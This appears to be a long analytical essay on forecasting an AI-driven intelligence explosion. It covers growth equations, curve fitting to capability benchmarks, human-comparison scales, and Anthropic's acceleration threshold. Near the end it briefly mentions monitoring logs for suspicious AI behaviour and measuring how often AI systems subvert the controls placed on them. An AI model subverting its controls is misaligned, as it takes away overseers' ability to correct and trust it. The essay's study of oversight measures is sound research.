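Davidson and Houlden discuss the related objection that they draw r independently of λα, the benefit from adding parallel researchers, even though r is defined as λα divided by β, the rate at which ideas get harder to find. They reply that the best evidence is about r itself. If that evidence indicates an r of 2 and a simulation draws a high λα, then β must also be high. This is a fair answer for r and λα, but it doesn't cover the initial speed-up.

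Even an average can depend on the chosen distribution. Li and colleagues found a median wait of 17.3 months in the cases where progress accelerates, but the average wait is infinite. The wait is inversely proportional to how far the exponent p exceeds 1. It is 16.65 months at 1.39, nearly 14 years at 1.039, and about 139 years at 1.0039. Any distribution that runs smoothly through the threshold gives some weight to values very close to 1, and these make the average infinite. Leaving out every exponent below 1.01 would give a finite average from practically the same evidence.

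These percentages are most useful for comparison. If changing a single assumption barely moves the share of explosive runs, that assumption matters little within that model. Epoch AI recommends a similar check to users of GATE when a result looks odd. They should change the settings slightly and see whether the result holds, because the program that solves the model can fail for some combinations of inputs. Varying the equations in the same way is also worthwhile, although it takes more work.

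### Why use such simple equations?

Ord, who makes several of these criticisms, also gives the best defence of the models. According to Li and colleagues, Chan and colleagues already treat the infinity as the point where the model breaks down. Before that point, a hyperbola could still fit some important part of the path better than equally simple alternatives, and explain why progress is speeding up. Similarly, an exponential describes the growth of bacteria in a dish well until they start to run out of food.

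A process with a high ceiling can follow a hyperbola closely for a long way before the ceiling noticeably slows it. If growth with p = 2 has an added term that stops it at a million times the starting level, then capability that has risen 10,000-fold is still growing at 99% of the speed the pure hyperbola predicts at that level. The hyperbola therefore approximates growth up to that level closely, even though it wrongly predicts that capability will become infinite.

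The practical concern remains even if the infinity is removed. Ord points out that AI could make research ten times as fast, giving the world a decade of progress every year, without changing the shape of the curve. Whether growth is hyperbolic or doubly exponential matters little to someone who wants to know whether the next two years will bring ten years' worth of progress. But this defence of equations that reach infinity works only if the modeller says where they stop being useful. A generation-time floor of one month would put that point in a very different place from a floor of one day.

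The other defence is that critics can challenge a written equation. The *Dec 2025 Update* argues that people who forecast without a model still weigh the same considerations, but do so implicitly. titotal could show that the superexponential trend in *AI 2027* hardly depended on the current time horizon only because the forecasters had published the formula. The newer model also lets users replace that trend with an exponential or an even slower one.

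## Where does the shape of a curve still carry the argument?

Different equations can turn the same inputs into very different forecasts. In April 2026, Epoch AI tried to use records of AI capability to choose between them. The records showed that progress had sped up, but not which curve to extend. Anyone who extends a capability chart by several years therefore still has to choose the curve. They also have to choose the scale of the vertical axis, which can make the same progress look like a straight line or an explosion.

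### Eight curves through the same points

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares eight curves on four measures of capability. Two of the measures are the Epoch Capabilities Index and the logarithm of METR's time horizon. Epoch AI built the third from several mathematics benchmarks and the fourth from WeirdML, a benchmark on which a model gets five attempts to submit working code. The curves range from a single straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date.

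Epoch AI fitted each curve to the early part of a record, used it to predict the later part, then added one more observation and repeated the process. It ranked the curves mainly by their average error over the following six months. This is a better test than measuring how closely each curve fits all the points, because a flexible curve can fit noise in the past data and then predict badly.

Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration since 2023. On those three, the best predictions came from fitting one straight line to reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, and another to all other models. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. On the fourth, WeirdML, a single straight line gave the best predictions.

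On any one measure, however, several upward-bending curves also did well, so Epoch AI could not give a precise growth rate. An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose an index has risen from about 125 to 150 in two years, and its pace has gone from 10 points a year to 15. All four of these curves fit that description:

| Curve | One year ago | In six months | In five years |
|---|---|---|---|
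| Straight line with one bend, a year ago | 135 | 157.5 | 225 |
| Quadratic | 136.3 | 157.8 | 256 |
| Exponential | 136.4 | 157.9 | 280 |
| Hyperbola | 136.5 | 157.9 | 321 |

Over the next six months the predictions differ by less than half a point, far too little to detect in a noisy index. After five years they differ by almost 100 points, and the hyperbola reaches infinity four years after that. Passing a six-month test is some reason to trust a curve for the next six months, but a forecaster who extends it to 2031 needs another reason for choosing it, such as a theory of what drives progress.

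In the fit with two straight lines, the faster line begins with a change in how companies built their models. Epoch AI notes that several things changed within a few months, including heavier use of reinforcement learning and more computation at run time. If one new method could change the trend in 2024, another could speed it up or slow it down later. The fit also explains the acceleration without assuming that AI is speeding up AI research, so the acceleration alone is weak evidence for an intelligence explosion.

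The acceleration may also be confined to certain kinds of task. The three measures that sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and companies have concentrated their training. Epoch AI suggests that WeirdML might be an exception because companies haven't focused on training models to work under its tight limits on attempts and tools. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, which is too little to detect a bend reliably.

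*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) suggests a less flattering explanation, that part of the bend could come from a switch to new tests. Around the time reasoning models appeared, researchers also released many new tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which suited the new models. These tests separate strong models from weak ones about 1.5 times as sharply as the older tests do. METR's set of tasks has a similar switch, from very short software tasks to longer ones, so the measures that agree about the bend may share the same flaw. Lewis calls the evidence far from conclusive, but results from WeirdML, a single benchmark with no such switch, also fit this explanation.

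### The same progress on two axes

A straight-line forecast depends on the axis it is drawn on. METR's figures of a 27-hour horizon and a doubling time of 3.6 months imply that the horizon recently rose from 13.5 to 27 hours in 3.6 months. A straight line through those two points reaches about 2,700 hours in two years on a logarithmic axis, but 117 hours on an ordinary one. Horizons have been doubling since 2019, which strongly supports using the logarithmic axis to extend this trend but doesn't show whether a doubled horizon means doubled capability.

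Lewis shows that treating capability as proportional to the horizon leads to a strange result. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719 minutes, so this single update would be a larger advance than everything in the history of AI up to Opus 4.5. He also found that the logarithm of the horizon rises almost linearly with the percentage of METR's tasks that a model completes, with the horizon doubling for about every six additional percentage points. The same test results therefore show a gentle slope or a steep exponential, depending on whether someone plots the percentage or the horizon.

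The Epoch Capabilities Index also depends on the shape of a curve. To combine benchmarks, Ho and colleagues assumed that a model's score rises roughly linearly with its capability over the middle of each benchmark's range. The index uses an S-shaped curve that flattens near 0% and 100%. On a typical benchmark, going from 27% to 50% counts as one unit of capability, and going from 50% to 88% counts as two. This convention is reasonable, but a different S-shaped curve could fit the scores about as well and would space the models differently.

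Ord uses chess as an example of progress that is equally correct to call linear or exponential. Researchers often report that chess programs have improved linearly, because their Elo ratings have risen by roughly the same number of points each year. The Elo scale is logarithmic, so a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1 in favour of the stronger player, and a lead of 800 means 100 to 1. A program that gains 50 points a year is therefore improving exponentially in its odds of beating a fixed opponent, by a factor of ten every eight years.

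Taking logarithms can't remove an infinity, because if a quantity grows without limit by some date, so does its logarithm. Ord concludes that the choice between these two axes doesn't affect whether growth reaches infinity, although it can affect whether growth counts as superexponential. Other changes of scale do remove the infinity. His example is a machine's average time between failures, compared with the percentage of tasks it gets right. Suppose the percentage rises by one point a month:

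| Month | Tasks done correctly | Average number of tasks per failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10 |
| 5 | 95% | 20 |
| 8 | 98% | 50 |
| 9 | 99% | 100 |
| 10 | 100% | Infinite |

The last column is a perfect hyperbola, with a growth exponent (p) of 2, even though there is no feedback loop and the machine has only made steady progress towards doing a certain kind of task without mistakes.

Ord thinks METR's time horizon behaves somewhat like the last column. The superexponential curve in *AI 2027* reaches an infinite horizon, but an AI with an infinite horizon would be perfectly reliable only on the kinds of task in METR's set, whatever their length. It might still lack creativity or need many examples to learn, and another AI might do harder tasks with much less computation. A horizon is also a duration, not a speed, so Ord doubts that an infinite one would make each generation of AI arrive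 sooner.

### From the village idiot to Einstein

Many writers have avoided abstract units by measuring intelligence in comparison with people. *My Childhood Role Model* (Yudkowsky, 2008) describes the usual scale of intelligence as running from the village idiot to Einstein. It replaces that scale with a longer line on which a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein are all near the left end, with the two people almost touching and most of the line to the right of Einstein.

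Yudkowsky defended this spacing on anatomical grounds: Einstein and the village idiot both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and both differ far more in design from a chimpanzee than from each other. When the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the diagram in 2006, he objected that Einstein should be a long way to the right. Yudkowsky attributed the disagreement to a cultural gap, since he had read about planet-sized minds at twelve, though he admitted that arguing from fiction is a fallacy.

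Bostrom, whose takeoff diagram used human ability as its baseline, turned this spacing into a claim about time in a 2015 talk. CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, quotes him as saying that AI takes many years of hard work to reach the level of a mouse, many more to reach a chimpanzee and more again to reach the village idiot. It passes the physicist Ed Witten "a few moments later". His claim also assumes that AI crosses short distances in brain design quickly.

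Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, called the argument from similar brains "superficially plausible" and set out to question it. She and her colleagues at the research group AI Impacts looked up how long AI had taken to cross the human range in particular skills. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (AI Impacts, 2020) gives the longest of these times, AI Impacts (2020) gives three others, and *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (Alexander, 2017) gives the time for Go.

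| Skill | Part of the human range | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner to superhuman | About 49 years |
| English draughts | Beginner to superhuman | Over 30 years |
| StarCraft | Beginner to high professional | About 20 years |
| Go | Below children with a large handicap to world champion | About 20 years |
| Recognising images | Untrained person to trained person | 3 years |

Human chess ratings run from about 800 for a beginner to a record of 2,882, a gap that implies odds of about 160,000 to 1 in the stronger player's favor. The brains of a beginner and a world champion have the same parts too, so similar anatomy doesn't imply similar performance. Yudkowsky could answer that chess ratings reflect years of practice and that he meant general intelligence. But performance is the more useful measure of what employers and rivals will notice about an AI.

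The times in the table don't show how long AI will take to cross the human range in research, because they also depend on how fast the inputs grew. Suppose the progress in chess came only from hardware that doubled every two years for 49 years, a gain of about 24 million times. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, the same gain would take a little over seven years. Even within one game, the apparent speed depends on the starting point. Alexander points out that Go programs took twenty years to overtake people, but only six months to go from never having beaten a professional in a fair game to beating the champion Lee Sedol.

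The spacing alone therefore gives little support to Bostrom's "moments". AI could cross the range that quickly if it were already improving itself explosively, but then the explosion would explain the short crossing, and using the crossing as evidence for the explosion would be circular.

### School ages on a compute chart

In *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024), a former OpenAI researcher, added human comparisons to a chart with real data. The chart plots effective compute on a logarithmic axis, likens GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4, released four years later, to a smart high-schooler, and extends the trend to an automated AI researcher. Computing power and algorithms each contribute about half an order of magnitude a year, so together they multiply effective compute tenfold annually. Aschenbrenner also counted "unhobbling" gains, such as turning a chatbot into an agent,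 and called artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2027 "strikingly plausible".

The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* sets out the argument that effective compute can grow another 100,000-fold by 2027, and that a jump of the same size as the last one should bring a comparable gain in ability. The claim about compute has good support, since tenfold growth a year is close to the 10.7-fold rate in Crox's later comparison.

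The claim about ability depends on the curve's labels. GPT-4 outscored most high-school students on standardised tests, but Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, calls the comparison with a bright high-schooler the argument's first leap of faith. A high-schooler can learn a summer job in a few weeks, which GPT-4 could not. Having read most of the internet would also help a test-taker on exams in ways that don't carry over to research.

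The equal steps are also a choice. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Ord said that in the relationship behind AI scaling charts, halving the remaining error takes a million times as much compute. At that rate, multiplying compute by ten five times removes about 44% of the error. One can describe the same increase in compute as thirteen years of growing up or as slightly less than one halving of the error, and the two descriptions lead to very different expectations for the next increase.

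A scale based on school ages also has an upper limit. If one jump takes an AI from age four to seventeen, the next takes it to thirty, a plausible age for a researcher, and the one after that to forty-three. No stage of human development corresponds to superintelligence, so a reader who extends the line past the researcher has to imagine what lies there.

### Standard deviations of research taste

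The AI Futures Model uses a more careful human scale for research taste, on which every three standard deviations multiply the value of an experiment by 3.7. In the forecasters' survey of 12 people, each standard deviation seemed to be worth about as much near the top of the field as over the whole upper half. These impressions offer limited support for even spacing within the human range.

Above that range, the standard deviation loses its original meaning as a unit. It converts a person's rank into a distance by assuming that ability follows a bell curve. Three standard deviations above the median corresponds to about one researcher in 740, and nine would correspond to one in nine billion billion.

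The model's milestones depend on this scale. The AI Futures Project defines a superintelligent AI researcher as one whose lead over the best human researcher at a company is twice that person's lead over the median researcher. How good such an AI is depends on the axis along which one doubles the lead:

| Axis | Best human | Superintelligent AI researcher | Value per experiment, compared with the median |
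|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviations | 3 | 3 + 2 × 3 = 9 | 51 times |
| Value per experiment | 3.7 | 3.7 + 2 × 2.7 = 9.1 | 9.1 times |

With Lifland's median settings, an AI would need about a thousand times as much effective compute to get from the lower value to the higher one. The forecasters had good reason to use standard deviations, since their survey supports that spacing among people. But the definition fixes a level of ability only once somebody has chosen the axis, though it sounds as if it does so on its own.

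### From effective compute to superintelligence

The same model shows how many conversions separate the quantity in the equations from the word in the conclusion:

| Conversion | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Chips and algorithms into effective compute | Records, with wide uncertainty about algorithms |
| Effective compute into research taste | A small survey, and the speed at which AI passed people in other skills |
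| Research taste into a superintelligent researcher | Extension beyond the human range |
| Skill at AI research into skill at everything | A conversion that the forecasters call "very rough" |

The last conversion matters most to people outside the field. Superintelligence requires a lead at virtually all cognitive tasks, but the model's equations only describe research on AI software. An AI that was superb at that research could presumably learn a great deal else, which is a serious reason to expect broad abilities to follow. But we can't infer from the model's growth rate how quickly they would follow in fields such as medicine or diplomacy, where experiments are slow and nobody can score most answers automatically.

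Davidson and Houlden partly avoid the problem by measuring a software intelligence explosion in years of ordinary AI progress. People have lived through such years, and a forecast of three years' progress in one year involves no claim about Einstein. The unit is less helpful for larger amounts of progress, because nobody has seen what ten further years of progress from a fully automated laboratory would look like.

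### The case for extending the line

Despite these problems, a chart with real measurements on both axes shows what has happened, and anyone can later check an extension of it. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) remarks that drawing a line and extending it somehow works well enough to be a state-of-the-art way of forecasting AI. The researchers also think that people have to rely on "vibes" to estimate how much effective compute would match the best researchers. The AI Futures Project's best guess is that extending measured trends has a better record than intuition alone.

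*AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* sets a stricter standard for which trends to extend. It advises against extending trends on benchmarks that combine different kinds of tasks, because their designers' choices stretch some parts of the scale and compress others. Adding more benchmarks helps less than one would hope, since twenty that show the same trend might provide only as much evidence as three independent ones. The essay has fewer objections to extending trends in measures with natural units, such as time horizons and the speed-up that people get from AI.

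Aschenbrenner's chart is a good test of the method because it extends the line to 2027, which is now close. Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher that year, whereas Cotra's far more elaborate calculation in 2020 pointed to about 2050. One near success among many published charts doesn't show that the method is reliable, and Aschenbrenner had four more years of data than Cotra. But the forecast did well where it had the most support, over a few years of continued growth in effective compute, and its endpoint was a level of ability that people already have.

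## What did estimation change in the debate?

When Bostrom sorted takeoffs into fast, moderate and slow in 2014, his classes ran from minutes to centuries, and he had only arguments for choosing between them. A century is about 50 million times as long as a minute. Forecasters now give probabilities for periods of months and years, and say which inputs these depend on. But part of the narrowing comes from a change in the question, because they start and stop the clock at different levels of capability:

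| Forecast | Takeoff starts when AI | Takeoff ends when AI | How long it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 2014 | Matches a representative adult | Far exceeds all humanity combined | Probably "explosive" |
| Davidson, 2023 | Can do 20% of cognitive tasks | Can do all of them | 25% chance of under 1 year, 20% chance of over 10 |
| *AI 2027*, 2025 | Outperforms the best coders | Is superintelligent | Median 13 months, with a small chance of over 70 years |
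| AI Futures Model, 2025 (Lifland's settings) | Can replace a company's coding staff | Is superintelligent | 26% chance of under 1 year, median about 5 |

Davidson put a 55% probability on takeoff lasting between one and ten years, which is far more specific than Bostrom's classes, but the takeoff Davidson measured ends roughly where Bostrom's begins. The two later forecasts address a question closer to Bostrom's, and one of them, *AI 2027*, still includes very fast progress. Its superintelligence makes progress 2,000 times as fast as people would, or a year's worth in under four and a half hours, but only after about a year of slower acceleration.

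The estimates make it harder to defend the claim that a takeoff would last only an afternoon. With Davidson and Houlden's median assumptions, each doubling of software efficiency takes about 3% less time than the one before. At that rate, software would have to become about eight million times as efficient before the doubling time halved. Someone can still choose inputs that produce a takeoff that short, but they would have to assume much higher returns to research, and experiments and training runs that take almost no time.

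### A dispute that came down to one number

Bostrom and Benthall disagreed about recalcitrance, an AI system's resistance to improvement, but neither measured it, so nobody could work out how large an error would reverse either conclusion.

Davidson and Houlden have a similar disagreement with Ho and Whitfill, but they agree on much more. They all use Jones's equation and start from similar values of r, the returns to software research (1.4 and 1.29). They differ mainly on how much a fixed supply of chips would hold AI researchers back. Davidson and Houlden multiply r by 0.75 to allow for this, while Ho and Whitfill's estimate of how much research depends on compute amounts to multiplying it by 0.25.

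If we put 0.25 into Davidson and Houlden's calculation and leave the other steps unchanged, their central estimate of r falls from 1.2 to below 0.1. This overstates the drop, because a later step partly corrects for the same shortage of hardware. Without that step, r is about 0.5, still well below the threshold. Giving researchers different compute budgets at random, as Ho and Whitfill propose, would provide evidence on the 0.25 figure. No experiment could have settled the earlier dispute until someone defined a unit for recalcitrance.

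Judgements of plausibility still matter, but they now apply to the parameters. Davidson's view that labour can replace compute fairly easily rests largely on his sense of how much superintelligent researchers could achieve. Whitfill and Wu's estimates conflict, so they can't show whether he is right.

### Which evidence would change forecasters' minds?

In a pilot study, METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find out what evidence would bring two groups of forecasters closer together. One group was eight people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting, and the other was ten superforecasters, people with outstanding records in predicting all kinds of events.

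The main question was whether AI progress would become three times as fast. Participants estimated the chance that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. To compare two models, they had to imagine a team using the older model's algorithms and about three months to adapt them, and ask how much more compute it would need to match the newer model. They also estimated the chance of four extreme social outcomes, such as world energy use doubling or halving in a year. The median answers were:

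| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Progress becomes three times as fast | 20% | 8% |
| The same, if AI outperforms human researchers on month-long open-ended projects by 2027 | 20.5% | 18% |
| Each extreme social outcome | Over 18% | Under 0.5% |

The hypothetical test result reduced the two groups' disagreement about acceleration from 12 points to 2.5, almost entirely because the superforecasters changed their estimate. AI beating people on the day-long problems in RE-Bench would have made little difference, since many participants already expected that to happen by 2027.

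Nothing in the study did the same for the social outcomes. Both groups raised their estimates when they assumed that progress would become three or even ten times as fast, but the estimates stayed far apart. The experts generally thought that such an acceleration would mean AGI and that AGI would change energy use enormously. The superforecasters doubted that AGI would change energy use so much, because of physical barriers and human intervention. Better estimates of r wouldn't resolve this disagreement, since r describes only AI research.

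There were only 18 participants, and some of their answers differed by several orders of magnitude, so the medians could easily have been different. METR calls the results only suggestive. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, a later survey, found similar agreement on measurable quantities. Experts and superforecasters usually expect similar progress, and when they differ, experts tend to expect more. For the capacity of the largest data centres in 2030, the experts' median was 92 gigawatts and the superforecasters' was 86, a difference that was not statistically significant.

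Predictions about a single year don't reveal whether AGI is near or decades away. Epoch AI checked a set of forecasts for 2025 and found that people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 had done about as well as people who expected it later. That year's results therefore gave little reason to favor Lifland's median AGI date of around 2031 over Erdil's view that AGI was decades away.

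### A growth rate in a company's safety policy

Anthropic added a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research to its safety policy in October 2024, and has revised it several times. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives two ways to meet it. Models could become able to replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five. Or there could be a "dramatic acceleration" of progress, for which the policy sets three conditions:

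1. Anthropic observes or expects capabilities to improve twice as fast as it would expect without much help from AI, and twice as fast as they ever did over at least three generations of models without such help.
2. Automated research could plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to causes such as more staff or more chips.
3. Progress seems likely to accelerate even more if the trend continues.

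In the policy's example, compute normally triples in a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, so effective compute grows ninefold. Doubling the pace means fitting two such years of progress into one, which is 81-fold growth. If compute still only triples, algorithms have to improve 27-fold in that year, which would normally take three years. The policy therefore distinguishes doubling the pace of progress from doubling researchers' productivity.

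The July revision also deals with the possibility Naam raised, that better AI might only prevent a slowdown. Anthropic would not count the threshold as met if progress stayed steady but would have been far slower without AI, because the steady trend might continue. The company wants the threshold to mark the start of dramatic self-improvement, and admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

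Four months later, Anthropic had to apply its policy's acceleration threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of the prospectus for the company's stock market listing. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened. On 10 November, it announced that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on its observations of current models. The day before, it had published an assessment that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the policy counts expected acceleration as well as observed acceleration.

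A numerical estimate gave outsiders a useful way to disagree. METR could challenge Anthropic's August estimate with its own calculation, although Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the July models had not crossed the threshold. METR also agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low. By 6 November, after METR published its finding that progress had roughly doubled, Cotra thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

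The November decision is harder for outsiders to check. Anthropic did not publish the forecasts behind it, or say which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected from them. METR saw forecasts for future models during its investigation, but Anthropic's redactions prevented it from reporting them. The public therefore knows the exact threshold but has seen little of the evidence that Anthropic met it.

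The threshold affects what Anthropic plans to do. For example, the company says it will keep complete logs of critical AI development work and use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems. It also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but won't commit to following them on its own.

### What companies could count

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose more than a dozen measures of how far AI has taken over AI research and what effects this has. They argue that benchmarks mostly test software engineering and leave out work such as deciding which ideas to pursue. Benchmarks also don't show how much of the work companies actually hand over to AI. Several of the proposed measures would help to replace guesses in the growth models:

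| Proposed measure | What modellers could use it for |
|---|---|
| Capital's share of research spending | The importance of compute relative to labour |
| Division of compute between uses | How much compute goes to experiments |
| Number of researchers | The growth of research input, and therefore r |
| How researchers spend their time | The tasks that people still do |

Other measures concern people's ability to oversee the research, such as how often companies use AI for high-stakes decisions and how often AI systems subvert the controls on them. These would be worth knowing even if progress never accelerated. The paper also recommends that companies track whether AI speeds up safety research as much as capabilities research, since safety may be harder to measure and therefore harder to automate.

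Its proposals include confidential reporting to governments, perhaps with only industry-wide totals. That would protect commercial secrets, but totals could omit data that modellers need. For example, estimating how easily labour replaces compute requires figures for individual companies over several years.

### The charge of false precision

Putting a number on a guess can make it look better supported than it is. The reader who objected to Davidson and Houlden's use of guesses by five lab employees also thought the evidence was too thin for a 40-page paper with growth equations and a simulation. One input allows for a 3- to 30-fold improvement on the brain's basic learning algorithm. The reader asked why the upper limit wasn't 300 or three million, since the known laws of physics barely constrain it.

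One author replied that the model is only four lines of code, and that the paper is long because it estimates each input in several ways. But the author accepted the criticism of that range, which covered all the improvements the paper had not listed separately and whose limits were guesses. The author also agreed that the overall range for how far software could improve should have been wider, which would make a very large explosion more likely. The author removed the word "exactly" from a description of the paper as forecasting how big the explosion would be, and added more warnings. An earlier draft had more warnings, but reviewers had found them excessive.

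The author still defended the simulation because it shows what the assumptions imply and lets other people try their own. The paper also had some evidence about how far progress could go. Ten years of progress would mean improving efficiency by about ten orders of magnitude, more than many technologies have ever achieved, so returns could easily fall too low on the way. The author thought the paper had at least as much evidence as *Superintelligence* or Yudkowsky's 2013 paper, and that those works were open to similar objections.

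Another reader compared the exercise to calculating the area of a square to ten digits when the length of its side is uncertain by 10%. With inputs this poor, a guess might be better. But uncertain inputs are a reason to round the result, as Davidson and Houlden did, not to avoid calculating it.

The first reader's question about the learning algorithm is easier to answer because the paper gave a number. Raising the upper limit from 30 to three million would raise the highest ceiling on software by a factor of 100,000. This would mainly affect forecasts of ten or more years of progress, since even the paper's lowest ceiling leaves room for about six years. It would have less effect on the 60% chance of three years of progress in one year, though a higher ceiling would also keep returns up for longer. Nobody could check a sketched curve this way. The charge is still fair as a warning to people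 who see only the 60%, because they can't tell from that figure how much of it came from guesses.

### How many of Thorstad's doubts have an answer?

Thorstad objects to the growth assumption itself. Chalmers assumed that greater intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems, and Bostrom assumed that improvement would stay fairly easy. Thorstad gives several reasons to expect the opposite, and later work answers some of them better than others.

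Later researchers have responded most directly to Thorstad's point that good ideas get harder to find. They accept it and try to measure how much harder. Davidson and Houlden's central estimate implies that cumulative research has to grow about 1.8-fold for each doubling of efficiency, just under the twofold limit for acceleration, while Ho and Whitfill's lowest estimate implies almost ninefold. Thorstad was right about the difficulty, but without a better measurement, it isn't enough to rule out an explosion.

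Thorstad also expects bottlenecks to slow growth. Researchers now express this objection as a low elasticity of substitution, but they haven't answered it, because their estimates for AI research fall on both sides of the threshold. They have mainly responded to the objection about physical limits by arguing that growth could continue for a long way before it had to stop. That is a reasonable reply to someone who thinks the limits are close, but researchers are guessing how far away the limits are.

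He also argues that intelligence may grow much more slowly than the resources that produce it. In chess and weather forecasting, for example, exponential growth in computing power has brought roughly steady gains in performance. Most models built on effective compute don't address this argument, because they measure efficiency rather than ability. Cunningham and colleagues come closest to addressing it by asking how much each point on a capability index adds to research productivity. If each point added enough, steady gains on the index could sustain an acceleration, but their tentative figures suggest that each point doesn't yet add enough.

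METR's finding at Anthropic suggests that AI is already speeding up its own development, which is evidence Thorstad did not have in 2024. But a doubling of the pace at one company is much less than the sustained growth he was arguing against. Davidson and Houlden also forecast much less than that, three years of progress in one year, so their forecast doesn't need evidence as strong as he demanded.
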